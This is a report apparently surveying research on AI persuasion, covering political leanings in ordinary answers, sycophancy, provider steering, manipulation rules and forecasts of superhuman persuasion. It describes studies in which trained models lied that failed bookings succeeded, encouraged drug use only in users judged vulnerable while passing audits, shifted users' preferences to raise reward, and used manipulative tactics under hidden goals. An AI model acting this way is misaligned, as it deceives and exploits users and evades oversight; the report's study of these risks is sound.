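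Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drove most of the changes. The trial's evidence for this is weaker than its evidence for the small role of personalisation, because the researchers randomised personalisation but not exposure. Everyone talked to an AI on all five days, and no comparison group answered the same daily questions without using it. Some of the rise could therefore come from familiarity with the survey, or from unimpressed people dropping out (about one in ten of those who began did not finish).

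The changes closest to preference shaping concerned AI itself. After five days, participants found it more acceptable for people to seek friendship and care from chatbots and to tell them intimate things. Participants whose model had no personalisation or remembered past conversations also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose model had the survey summary stayed as comfortable as before asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model working from a survey summary seems more like a machine than one that remembers past conversations, and so less like a replacement for a friend.

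## Whether assistants will influence users without being told to

If the conversations in that five-day trial made people less comfortable asking their friends for advice, that was unprompted influence, meaning influence by an assistant that nobody told to persuade. The large effects in earlier sections mostly came from models told to argue for a position. A nurse who asks an ordinary assistant about retraining talks to a model without such instructions, so the fifth premise of the growth argument needs another reason why the assistant would use its persuasive skill on her. Its answers might happen to lean to one side, its training might reward it for pleasing users or for changing them, or the company that runs it might decide to steer users.

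### Leanings in ordinary answers

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested how language models' political leanings affect voters. While Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump for US president, they had 695 registered voters discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. They did not prompt the models to persuade anyone. Another 240 voters wrote down their own thoughts on political questions instead. All the voters divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the discussion or writing task.

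Compared with the writing group, Llama 3 raised Biden's share by 1.5 points, Claude by 1.7 and GPT-4 by 2.3, each with a standard error of 0.7. The study's abstract instead reports that Biden's lead among those who talked to a model grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. That figure counts anyone who gives Biden 51 points as a full vote, so it can jump when undecided people shift slightly. About 24% of the people who started at exactly 50 ended up leaning towards Biden, but that group's average rose only to 54.2.

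Potter and colleagues had 18 models vote 100 times each between Biden and Trump, and 16 chose Biden every time. The models also refused to answer 36% of questions about the harm done by Biden's policies, compared with 17% of those about Trump's, and wrote longer answers about the benefits of Biden's policies than of Trump's. Post-training seems to have strengthened the preference for Biden. One Mixtral model gave Trump 53 of its 100 votes before post-training and none afterwards.

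Models with a stronger leaning did not always have a larger effect. Llama 3 favoured Biden the most and moved undecided voters the most, to 57 points, but among Trump supporters it raised Biden's share only from 6.8 to 7.6. Claude, which was less one-sided, raised it from 9.1 to 12.6. Some Trump supporters were so annoyed by what they heard that they moved further towards Trump.

Some later studies also found that ordinary answers can change opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Potter's experiment and a 2026 preprint by Yousefi and Madsen as evidence that everyday conversations with chatbots can shift political views. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbot summaries of historical events changed readers' social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this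 happened even when the summaries were accurate and answered neutral questions.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's own position. That average alone does not show whether a model without instructions to persuade would have had the same effect. The paper also found that models look moderate overall only because their strongly partisan positions on different topics cancel out, so a user who asks about a single topic could encounter a much stronger leaning than the model's overall position suggests.

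An accurate answer can still favour one choice through its framing. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change American defence spending after talking to either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the issue around particular values. The chatbots that did this changed people's budgets without partisan argument or misinformation. The researchers chose those frames deliberately, but an ordinary assistant also has to frame its answers somehow. If the nurse asks about retraining, it can begin with salaries or with what she would be leaving behind.

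### One leaning and many users

An effect of about two points is small, and a friend with strong opinions could probably match it. But friends disagree with one another. Suppose a million people each talk to a different friend, and each friend moves them by 2 points in a random direction. Everyone changes, but the average opinion typically moves by only

2 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.002 points.

If they all consult an assistant that favors the same side with everyone, the average moves by 2 points, a thousand times as much. Rival campaigns also answer each other's arguments, but a user who hears only the assistant's version gets no rebuttal.

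Using several assistants helps only if their leanings differ. The 18 models that Potter and colleagues tested came from 14 developers but nearly always voted the same way.

A sycophantic assistant, by contrast, makes people on both sides surer of what they already thought, so the average opinion may not move. In that case, a poll of average opinion would show no influence even if every user had become more certain.

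### Training on users' approval

Sycophancy can come from training on approval, and the same training can teach a model worse habits. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a version of Llama 3 that already had safety training and almost always behaved well. They then repeated a simple loop:

1. The model talks to simulated users, whom another language model plays.
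2. The simulated users give its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
3. Training makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely.
4. The updated model talks to more users, until the ratings stop improving.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that their flight was booked, because they could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. It also learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

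At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. In a more important test, the model acted as a kind of therapist, and only 2% of users approved when it encouraged habits such as drug use. The rest preferred sound advice. If each user approves of only one kind of reply, then out of 100 users

- sound advice for everyone earns 98 approvals
- encouragement for everyone earns 2
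- encouragement for the vulnerable two and sound advice for the rest earns 100.

Training therefore favours the third policy, as long as the model can tell the users apart. It could, because the vulnerable users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in these users and give nearly everyone else good advice, even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. Knowledge of the user added little to political arguments, but here it was useful for selecting whom to manipulate.

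The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then steered more users away from booking, which is harder to catch. The model that exploited the 2% scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so an auditor who did not know which users to imitate could easily have approved it.

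The experiment's main weakness is that no real person took part. A language model playing a user might approve of things that almost no real user would. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of approving users is enough, and that the effect showed little sign of fading when they made the minority smaller. That is a good reply if such people exist and an assistant can recognise them, but the experiment assumed both. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters.

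Companies often train models on the judgements of paid raters instead of users. A model usually knows nothing about the individual rater, but it can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which such training led models to mislead human raters about factual and programming questions.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how a small flaw in the ratings can grow. If raters tend to favour answers that accept the user's premise, the reward model can learn that agreement is good, and further training then makes the assistant agree more than before. The paper proposes finding the model closest to the normally trained one that is no more sycophantic than the model was before this training.

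This has apparently happened in a real product. OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models too flattering, and *Position* (2026) treats this as a sign of what happens when developers optimise for short-term approval. The updates are good evidence that optimising for approval can accidentally distort an assistant, but not that a deployed assistant has learned to pick out vulnerable users, as the simulated one did.

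### When changing the user improves the score

Ratings reward a model for pleasing people as they are, but a system that interacts with someone for long enough might do better by making them easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob.

Bob starts out disliking them. He would score each step at −100 if the system shows him one and +10 if it leaves him alone. But a single exposure turns him into a believer, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at all n steps, and Bob always scores it by his preferences at the time, the totals are

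- leaving him alone: 10n
- showing him conspiracy theories: −100 + 100(n − 1) = 100n − 200.

| Steps | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories, by Bob's current preferences | Show conspiracy theories, by his original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

From the third step onwards, the system does better by converting Bob to conspiracy theories. Optimizing for Bob's satisfaction at every moment is enough to lead it to do this, even if it has no goal of spreading conspiracy theories.

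Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and a change from one to the other can't be undone. If the best possible long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will score highest by changing the person's preferences.

Limiting how far ahead the system plans would protect Bob, but it can make other problems worse. Clickbait brings the system an immediate reward, and the system has to plan further ahead to account for the trust it loses later. The system could instead use Bob's original preferences throughout, as in the last column of the table. But if he had started as a believer, it would then work to keep him one. A stricter rule allows only behaviour that every version of the person would prefer to inaction, and in Bob's case the system would then do nothing.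 Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find serious faults in all of them.

The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but is glad of the nudges once she has started. Many people would approve of the trainer. The nurse's case could be judged either way. An assistant scored on her satisfaction might make her content with nursing because that is easier than helping her through two hard years of retraining, but she might really be content.

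These examples are invented, and the incentive matters only if training rewards a model for effects that appear many steps later. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. Better training methods could remove that obstacle. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually gives users its own objectives while appearing to serve their wishes. This fits what happens to Bob, but the warning is not based on an experiment.

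### Steering by the provider

A company can influence users by instructing its assistant to do so, without waiting for training to produce that influence by accident. In the e-book experiment, one such instruction nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, compared with a search engine. Researchers at the University of Washington found a similar effect on political views. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* reports that 299 Republicans and Democrats took part in their experiments with ChatGPT, some of which covered obscure issues such as covenant marriage. The deliberately biased versions often worked by changing how they framed a topic, according to UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025).

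Declining to help can also be a form of steering. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a political contest can use the best models, the companies that supply them can tilt the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Users know when a model refuses their request, but they are less likely to notice that it refuses the other side less often.

A more ambitious provider could use a reward model built to persuade, like the one in the *Levers* experiments, or sell persuasion as a service to advertisers. Even a 1-point effect could be worth paying for across 100 million users.

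### What holds assistants back

The main developers have published rules against much of this. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, barred the assistant from steering users to pursue its own agenda, including by hiding relevant facts. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude allows influence through evidence and sound argument but not through techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. Google has included tests for harmful manipulation in its safety reports on Gemini.

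Such rules give outsiders a standard to hold a company to, but they do less about a leaning the company has not noticed or habits that training rewards despite the rules. The company can also rewrite them. European law is harder to change but narrower. Akbulut and colleagues note that the AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

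Their study at Google DeepMind shows how hard it would be to enforce a rule by looking for manipulative language. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, money and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One version was told to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. Another was told only to pursue the goal and not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, an AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's.

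Using these tactics over three times as often made no significant difference to what people believed or did about the policies. The instructed version had an advantage on some measures in the other two subjects. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while maligning opponents and sowing doubt were associated with more. The causation may run the other way, since a model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

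So a model can obey a rule against manipulation and still be about as persuasive as one that breaks it. Such rules may therefore do little to limit influence, but developers also lose little by enforcing them. The 8.8% suggests that a goal alone can bring out some manipulation. Ordinary assistants have no hidden goal, though, so the study can't show how often they manipulate.

More capable models may be more inclined to manipulate. *CogManip* (2026) put 13 models through 1,000 scenarios each, and an AI judge scored them on 15 manipulative strategies. Four models stood out as more manipulative than the rest, and all were among the five with the highest general ability scores. The other model in the top five, GPT-5.4, ranked second in ability but was not in the manipulative group, so capable models don't have to behave this way. The ability scores also came from a leaderboard based on which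 replies people prefer, which may reward some of the same charm that manipulative models use.

Users can also leave. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed that ChatGPT was flattering them and limited their use of it to practical tasks. One user said the flattery does people no good, but warned that "out of loneliness, you begin accepting it".

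Being able to stop talking to an assistant mainly protects the people it has failed to influence. Of the 58 Trump supporters in Potter and colleagues' experiment whose support fell after talking to a model, only two came away with a less favourable view of AI, and many wanted to keep talking. The people who complained about bias were often those the model had not persuaded.

People who oppose a political leaning look for it in AI assistants. DiGiuseppe and Robison, who found that accusations of bias make a model less persuasive, describe growing attacks on AI's neutrality, including Trump's executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Political parties are unlikely to campaign against nonpolitical influence, such as an assistant making nurses slightly too keen on software.

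### Capability and incentives

Of these kinds of influence, a model's leanings depend least on anyone's incentives, because they can arise without any company wanting them. A more capable model can support the same leaning with better facts, but the leaning itself need not grow. Potter and colleagues reduced the leanings of two Llama models by adjusting the models' internal activity, although they doubt that neutrality is always the right aim. Leanings also have the smallest measured effects so far.

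When a model is trained on user approval, its capability affects how precisely it can respond to any pressure to manipulate users, but whether that pressure exists depends on the incentives. A weak model might flatter everyone, while a more capable one could work out who wants flattery. Changing users' preferences to get a higher score requires even more of both, because the company has to reward long-term satisfaction or use, and the training methods have to be able to connect a conversation with a rating given a month later.

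Whether an assistant deliberately steers users depends mostly on incentives, because current models already do it well when asked. Greater persuasive skill makes steering more profitable, and so more tempting. The nurse might still be safer with a very persuasive assistant whose developer rewards accurate advice than with a less persuasive one whose developer rewards return visits.

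## Forecasts of superhuman persuasion

Several people who build or study AI expect it to become better at persuasion than any human. Some think it already is, while others rank today's models below a typical professional. They disagree partly about the evidence but mostly about what "superhuman persuasion" means.

### Three meanings of the term

In the weakest sense, an AI is superhuman if it beats experts at one text-based task. Hackenburg (2026) previewed the contest with champion debaters in *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, a talk subtitled "The Science of Superhuman Persuasion". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported the contest in *Import AI 462* (2026) under the heading "Superpersuasion". He called the results definitive but noted that humans can match the AI when it has to work under constraints.

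A more demanding meaning is that AI beats the best humans across many settings. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, divides persuasive ability into four tiers:

1. the median person
2. the median professional at their own work, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating
3. the best humans, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy, Bill Clinton in person or Donald Trump on television
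4. superhuman persuasion, which is meaningfully better than the third tier in several important respects.

In the most extreme sense, superhuman persuasion means that AI could persuade almost anyone to believe or do almost anything. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* quotes the writer Wei Dai, who imagined a system that could produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. Joining any discussion would then put people's values at risk. Elon Musk seemed to have something similar in mind in October 2026, when he posted that "super persuasive super intelligences" would overwhelm many people, perhaps including him.

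Under the first meaning, an AI only has to be more persuasive than a debater in a short typed conversation with the nurse about retraining. Under the second, it has to influence her more than the best recruiter could, by any means and over any period. Under the third, it has to be able to get her to resign even if that is plainly bad for her, and to do the same with nearly every other nurse.

An AI could be dangerous without meeting the third definition. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a future AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as a politician turning on a loyal adviser. According to the essay, probably no AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, but an AI probably would not need to do that to be dangerous.

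### What Barnes and Altman predicted

In 2021, Beth Barnes proposed three tests in *Risks from AI persuasion* that are more exact than most later definitions:

- *Highly competent persuasion.* People learn that they will talk to an AI avatar that may lie to them and can fake videos and sources. They talk to it for as long as they like. For the next few days, about half of them trust it more than any other source.
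- *A companion.* People can talk freely to an AI persona designed for them. After some months, about half have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.
- *An assistant.* An AI is so reliable on things people can check that about half of them prefer its advice to their friends' on things they can't check. They also let it filter their news.

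Barnes gave reasons to think that this could be possible in five to ten years, between 2026 and 2031. She also estimated the chance that about $100 million of work on persuasion, on top of general progress in AI, could produce such a system at least a year before AI could plan strategically over months. Her estimates, which she called "very made-up", were 15% for the first test and 30% for each of the others.

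In October 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. He did not define either term.

Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman described a different worry, in which the whole world talks to one model that "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone intending it. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. But Altman's scenario doesn't require exceptional skill, because a small leaning would be enough if it reached everyone.

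### How the forecasts have done

The three meanings give different scores:

| Meaning | Has AI reached it by December 2026? | Altman's order of events | Barnes's range, 2026 to 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating experts at one text task | yes | correct | reached by the start of the range |
| Beating the best humans across settings | no evidence that it has | undecided | undecided |
| Moving almost anyone to almost anything | no | undecided | undecided |

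Altman's success in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the comparison is between a narrow kind of persuasion and general intelligence, which is broad by definition. Models have also beaten experts at narrow tasks in mathematics and programming, so persuasion was not clearly ahead of other skills. If Linch is right that AI is still below the median professional at persuasion as a whole, persuasion may even be behind those skills, and Altman's forecast could turn out to be wrong.

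Barnes's tests set a much higher bar than the first row of the table. Nobody has run her test for highly competent persuasion, but the experiments on disclosure suggest that current models would fail it. GPT-5.6's influence roughly halved when people read its instructions, and people in Barnes's test would have a similar warning. No experiment has measured an AI companion's effect on its users' opinions over months.

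The assistant is closest to passing. Up to a fifth of users already ask an assistant for personal advice regularly, and five days of conversations left some people less comfortable asking their friends. That is still far from half of users preferring an assistant to their friends and letting it choose their news. The technology has arrived roughly when Barnes expected, since Simon describes models that can pass as human in long conversations and generated video that people can't tell from real footage.

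Her probabilities are not wrong just because these tests are still unmet. She thought each system would probably not arrive in time, and the period she considered has years left.

### Why a laboratory champion can rank below a professional

Linch accepts that AI beat debaters and canvassers but still places it between the median person and the median professional. These judgements are compatible because Linch is ranking a much wider set of skills, including holding attention, building relationships, founding ideologies and making some subjects unpleasant to think about. AI has beaten experts at hardly any of these skills.

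The ranking also depends on Linch weighting real-world effects more heavily than experiments. Tadepalli argues more fully that those effects are missing. Besides the midterm elections and failed foreign propaganda, he cites hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell to China. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, exposed the accounts, and Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

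He also draws a broader conclusion about skills that are hard to grade. For most of them, AI test scores can't be checked against outside evidence, but persuasion scores can, because successful persuasion should have visible results. If those results are missing, test scores for the other skills may also be misleading.

His evidence gives more support to the claim that AI has trouble getting an audience than to the claim that it is bad at persuading the audience it gets. By the earlier estimate, the texting campaign he cites would have won over at most 0.36% of the voters it contacted. Polls in key races were off by about four points, so they couldn't have detected an effect this small, even if the model was very persuasive. Looking for convincing fake accounts online has a similar problem, because the accounts people notice are mostly the unconvincing ones.

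The low reply rates in Tadepalli's evidence count against superhuman persuasion only if persuasion includes getting people to listen. Linch's definition includes this, which makes the rates good evidence that AI is far from the top tier. They don't undermine the laboratory wins under the first meaning, which covers only what happens once people are listening.

### Arguments for a low ceiling

Attitudes and the scales that measure them have limits. The 13.9 points from the contest with experts are about a quarter of the 58-point maximum in the earlier example. The practical limit for one conversation is surely lower than 58, but the data don't show how much lower. In 2025, Bocconi University announced that language models might be near the ceiling for a single political message. Conversations later moved people considerably further, so a ceiling for one format may not apply to another.

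Barnes argues from evolution that a stranger should find few easy tricks that work on people, because our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from not being manipulated. She adds that deliberate attempts to find such tricks, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, had little success, although MKUltra was apparently not very well run. Party loyalty also fits her argument, since only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between Republican and Democrat from 2011 to 2017. This supports a low limit on how much people can be persuaded in brief contact with someone they have no reason to trust. It is less relevant to an assistant that has given the nurse good advice for two years.

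There is more direct evidence that adding facts has diminishing returns. By the earlier rough estimate from the contest, going from 37 claims to 74 would add no more persuasive effect than going from 5 to 10. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests that models may also run out of accurate facts as they add more. Both problems limit persuasion by adding facts, but better arguments could avoid them.

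The evidence for limited attention as a limit on persuasion is the strongest, and it comes from both campaigns and experiments. It applies to persuaders who have to find an audience, but not to an assistant that people already open every day.

There is much less evidence about rival persuaders. Most experiments expose people to only one side, whereas a voter may soon hear the other. *Persuasion Tools* also quotes the suggestion that people already treat clever arguments as a security risk and consider who is making them. If persuasive arguments became easy to produce, people might rely even more on sources they trust. That would protect them from strangers but could give a trusted assistant more influence over them.

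Some data suggest that advice from a second AI can help users resist manipulation. The wardens described earlier cut a manipulative AI's success rate from 65% to 30%, but nobody had trained that AI to get past them. The essay on misaligned AIs gives further reasons for doubt. The second AI must be willing to expose a lie and able to detect it. A user who sees two AIs disagree may also ignore the disagreement or side with the one she already prefers.

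### Arguments for a high ceiling

Models may be more persuasive than experiments show. Linch compares two results on arguments like those posted on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. When OpenAI had contractors rate such arguments, GPT-4o's ranked at about the 78th percentile of human ones. In the University of Zurich's covert experiment on the forum, the AI accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users. If ability follows a bell curve, these results are 0.8 and 2.1 standard deviations above the average person.

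The comparison doesn't isolate hidden ability, because OpenAI measured how good the arguments seemed, while the Zurich team measured whether people said they had changed their minds. The Zurich system also chose the best of 16 replies and invented personal histories. Linch takes the result more seriously because of the lying, since people who use AI for harmful persuasion will lie too. That is fair, but part of the gap still comes from breaking rules that most researchers and professionals follow.

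Persuasion through a long relationship is probably the most important untested possibility. The essay on misaligned AIs argues that a trusted adviser doesn't need to win an argument. In its example, an AI has been right so often that a politician has learned to listen when it objects. It then tells him that his human adviser is undermining him. His staff and a think tank seem to confirm this, but they got their information from the same AI. He never sees the claim as an attempt at persuasion. Checking everything is also difficult, because officials who do so work more slowly than rivals who don't.

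This mechanism is plausible, but the example assumes that one AI controls nearly every source the politician consults. The data so far cover days or weeks, not years, and the eight-week field experiment did not test what happens when a trusted assistant advises people on their own decisions.

The limited data on voice and video, from the debt-collection calls and political videos mentioned earlier, point the other way. But no experiment has combined a lifelike avatar with fabricated evidence, as Barnes's test would. She suspects that a fake video could sway people even if they knew it might be fake.

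There is no direct data on whether planning over many conversations makes an AI more persuasive. It could help because, as Barnes points out, a persuader only needs to become a trusted source and bring the person back before the effect of each conversation wears off. An assistant that talks to the nurse every evening would have plenty of chances to do that.

Learning from outcomes has been tried on a small scale. Barnes calculated what $100 million would buy at $20 an hour:

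- hours of conversation: 100 million ÷ 20 = 5 million
- ten-minute conversations: 5 million × 6 = 30 million.

The reward model in the *Levers* experiments learned from 56,283 conversations, so this would be about 530 times as much data. Present models get most of their social knowledge from text and have had little training aimed at changing people's minds, so such training could help. However, the reward model made commercial models only 0.63 points more persuasive. People's answers right after a conversation also imperfectly predict what they will believe or do later, so a model could become very good at producing changes that don't last.

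The evidence for a low ceiling on persuasion is better, but partly because the limits are easier to test. A ten-minute experiment can show that extra facts help less and less, but not what two years of trust would add. The evidence makes it unlikely that an AI will soon talk almost any stranger into almost anything, but it is much less informative about an assistant that people rely on.

### How developers and official bodies treat the risk

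OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its 2023 policy on severe risks, included persuasion among the abilities it tracked. A model would reach the highest level if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests, which is close to the third meaning of superhuman persuasion.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and has a second list of risks that need more research. Persuasion isn't on that list either, though the list mentions "social engineering" as something an autonomous model might use in an attack. To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Severe means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people,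 or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

OpenAI's explanation was that persuasion did not fit these criteria. That is reasonable for gradual political influence, since propaganda is old and works slowly. But a model that met the 2023 definition could talk officials or engineers into almost anything, and it is hard to see which criterion that ability would fail to meet. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreeing that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but denying that this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

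The policy may change again. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the highest threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update as the policy in force. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has sections on containing models, monitoring them and preventing their misuse, but none devoted to persuasion.

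Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. This avoids the argument over the word "superhuman", because a model could cause that much harm by reaching many people, even if it were no more persuasive than the best human. But it requires a judgement about harm that test conversations with a few thousand volunteers can't settle.

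Persuasive skill is also useful, which makes any threshold for it hard to set. In the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind gives the example of persuading people to change bad habits. She says her teams keep working on better tests of persuasiveness, but that the real question is what kind of society people want.

Official bodies have mostly treated manipulation as a serious risk with limited evidence of harm so far. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies signing its safety chapter must assess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI content could match human content in experiments, and that real manipulation with AI had occurred but was not yet widespread. The report came out in February, before the contest with experts, so its comparison with humans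 is out of date, but its caution about real-world effects still holds.

### What to look for by the end of 2028

The simplest test of the ceiling would randomly assign people to talk with a leading model from either 2026 or 2028, using the same issues, prompts and time limits. Based on the trend in computing power, the expected gain over those two years is about 2.2 points. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 2,600 people would be enough to detect this gain reliably. A gain near zero would be evidence of a low ceiling for short conversations, while a gain of five points or more would suggest that training can still make models much more persuasive.

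A test of the second meaning would need to have AI compete with leading salespeople or negotiators by voice, over several weeks, for decisions that cost the listener real money. Companies may run this test before researchers do, because insurers and debt collectors already record how much money each caller brings in and have good reason to replace their best callers if an AI does better. If AI still loses to those callers in 2028, Linch's ranking will look sound, even if AI wins many text debates.

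Researchers could also run a harmless version of Barnes's first test. They would warn people that an avatar may lie, let it argue for false answers to trivial questions, and ask them a few days later which source they trusted most. If about half chose the avatar, warnings would be a much weaker defence than they now seem.

The repeat of the eight-week experiment suggested earlier would cover personal decisions as well as policies. If it also included newer models and followed some people for a year, it would show whether laboratory gains reach ordinary use. If the covert effect stayed near 1 point while newer models kept improving in the laboratory, Tadepalli's case would be stronger. If the effect rose to 5 points on personal decisions, attention would no longer give much protection to people who use assistants every day.

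The American presidential election in November 2028 will provide an easier measure. Campaigns will have better models and two more years of practice, so if reply rates are still near 1 or 2%, that would suggest that persuasive skill does little to get people to engage.
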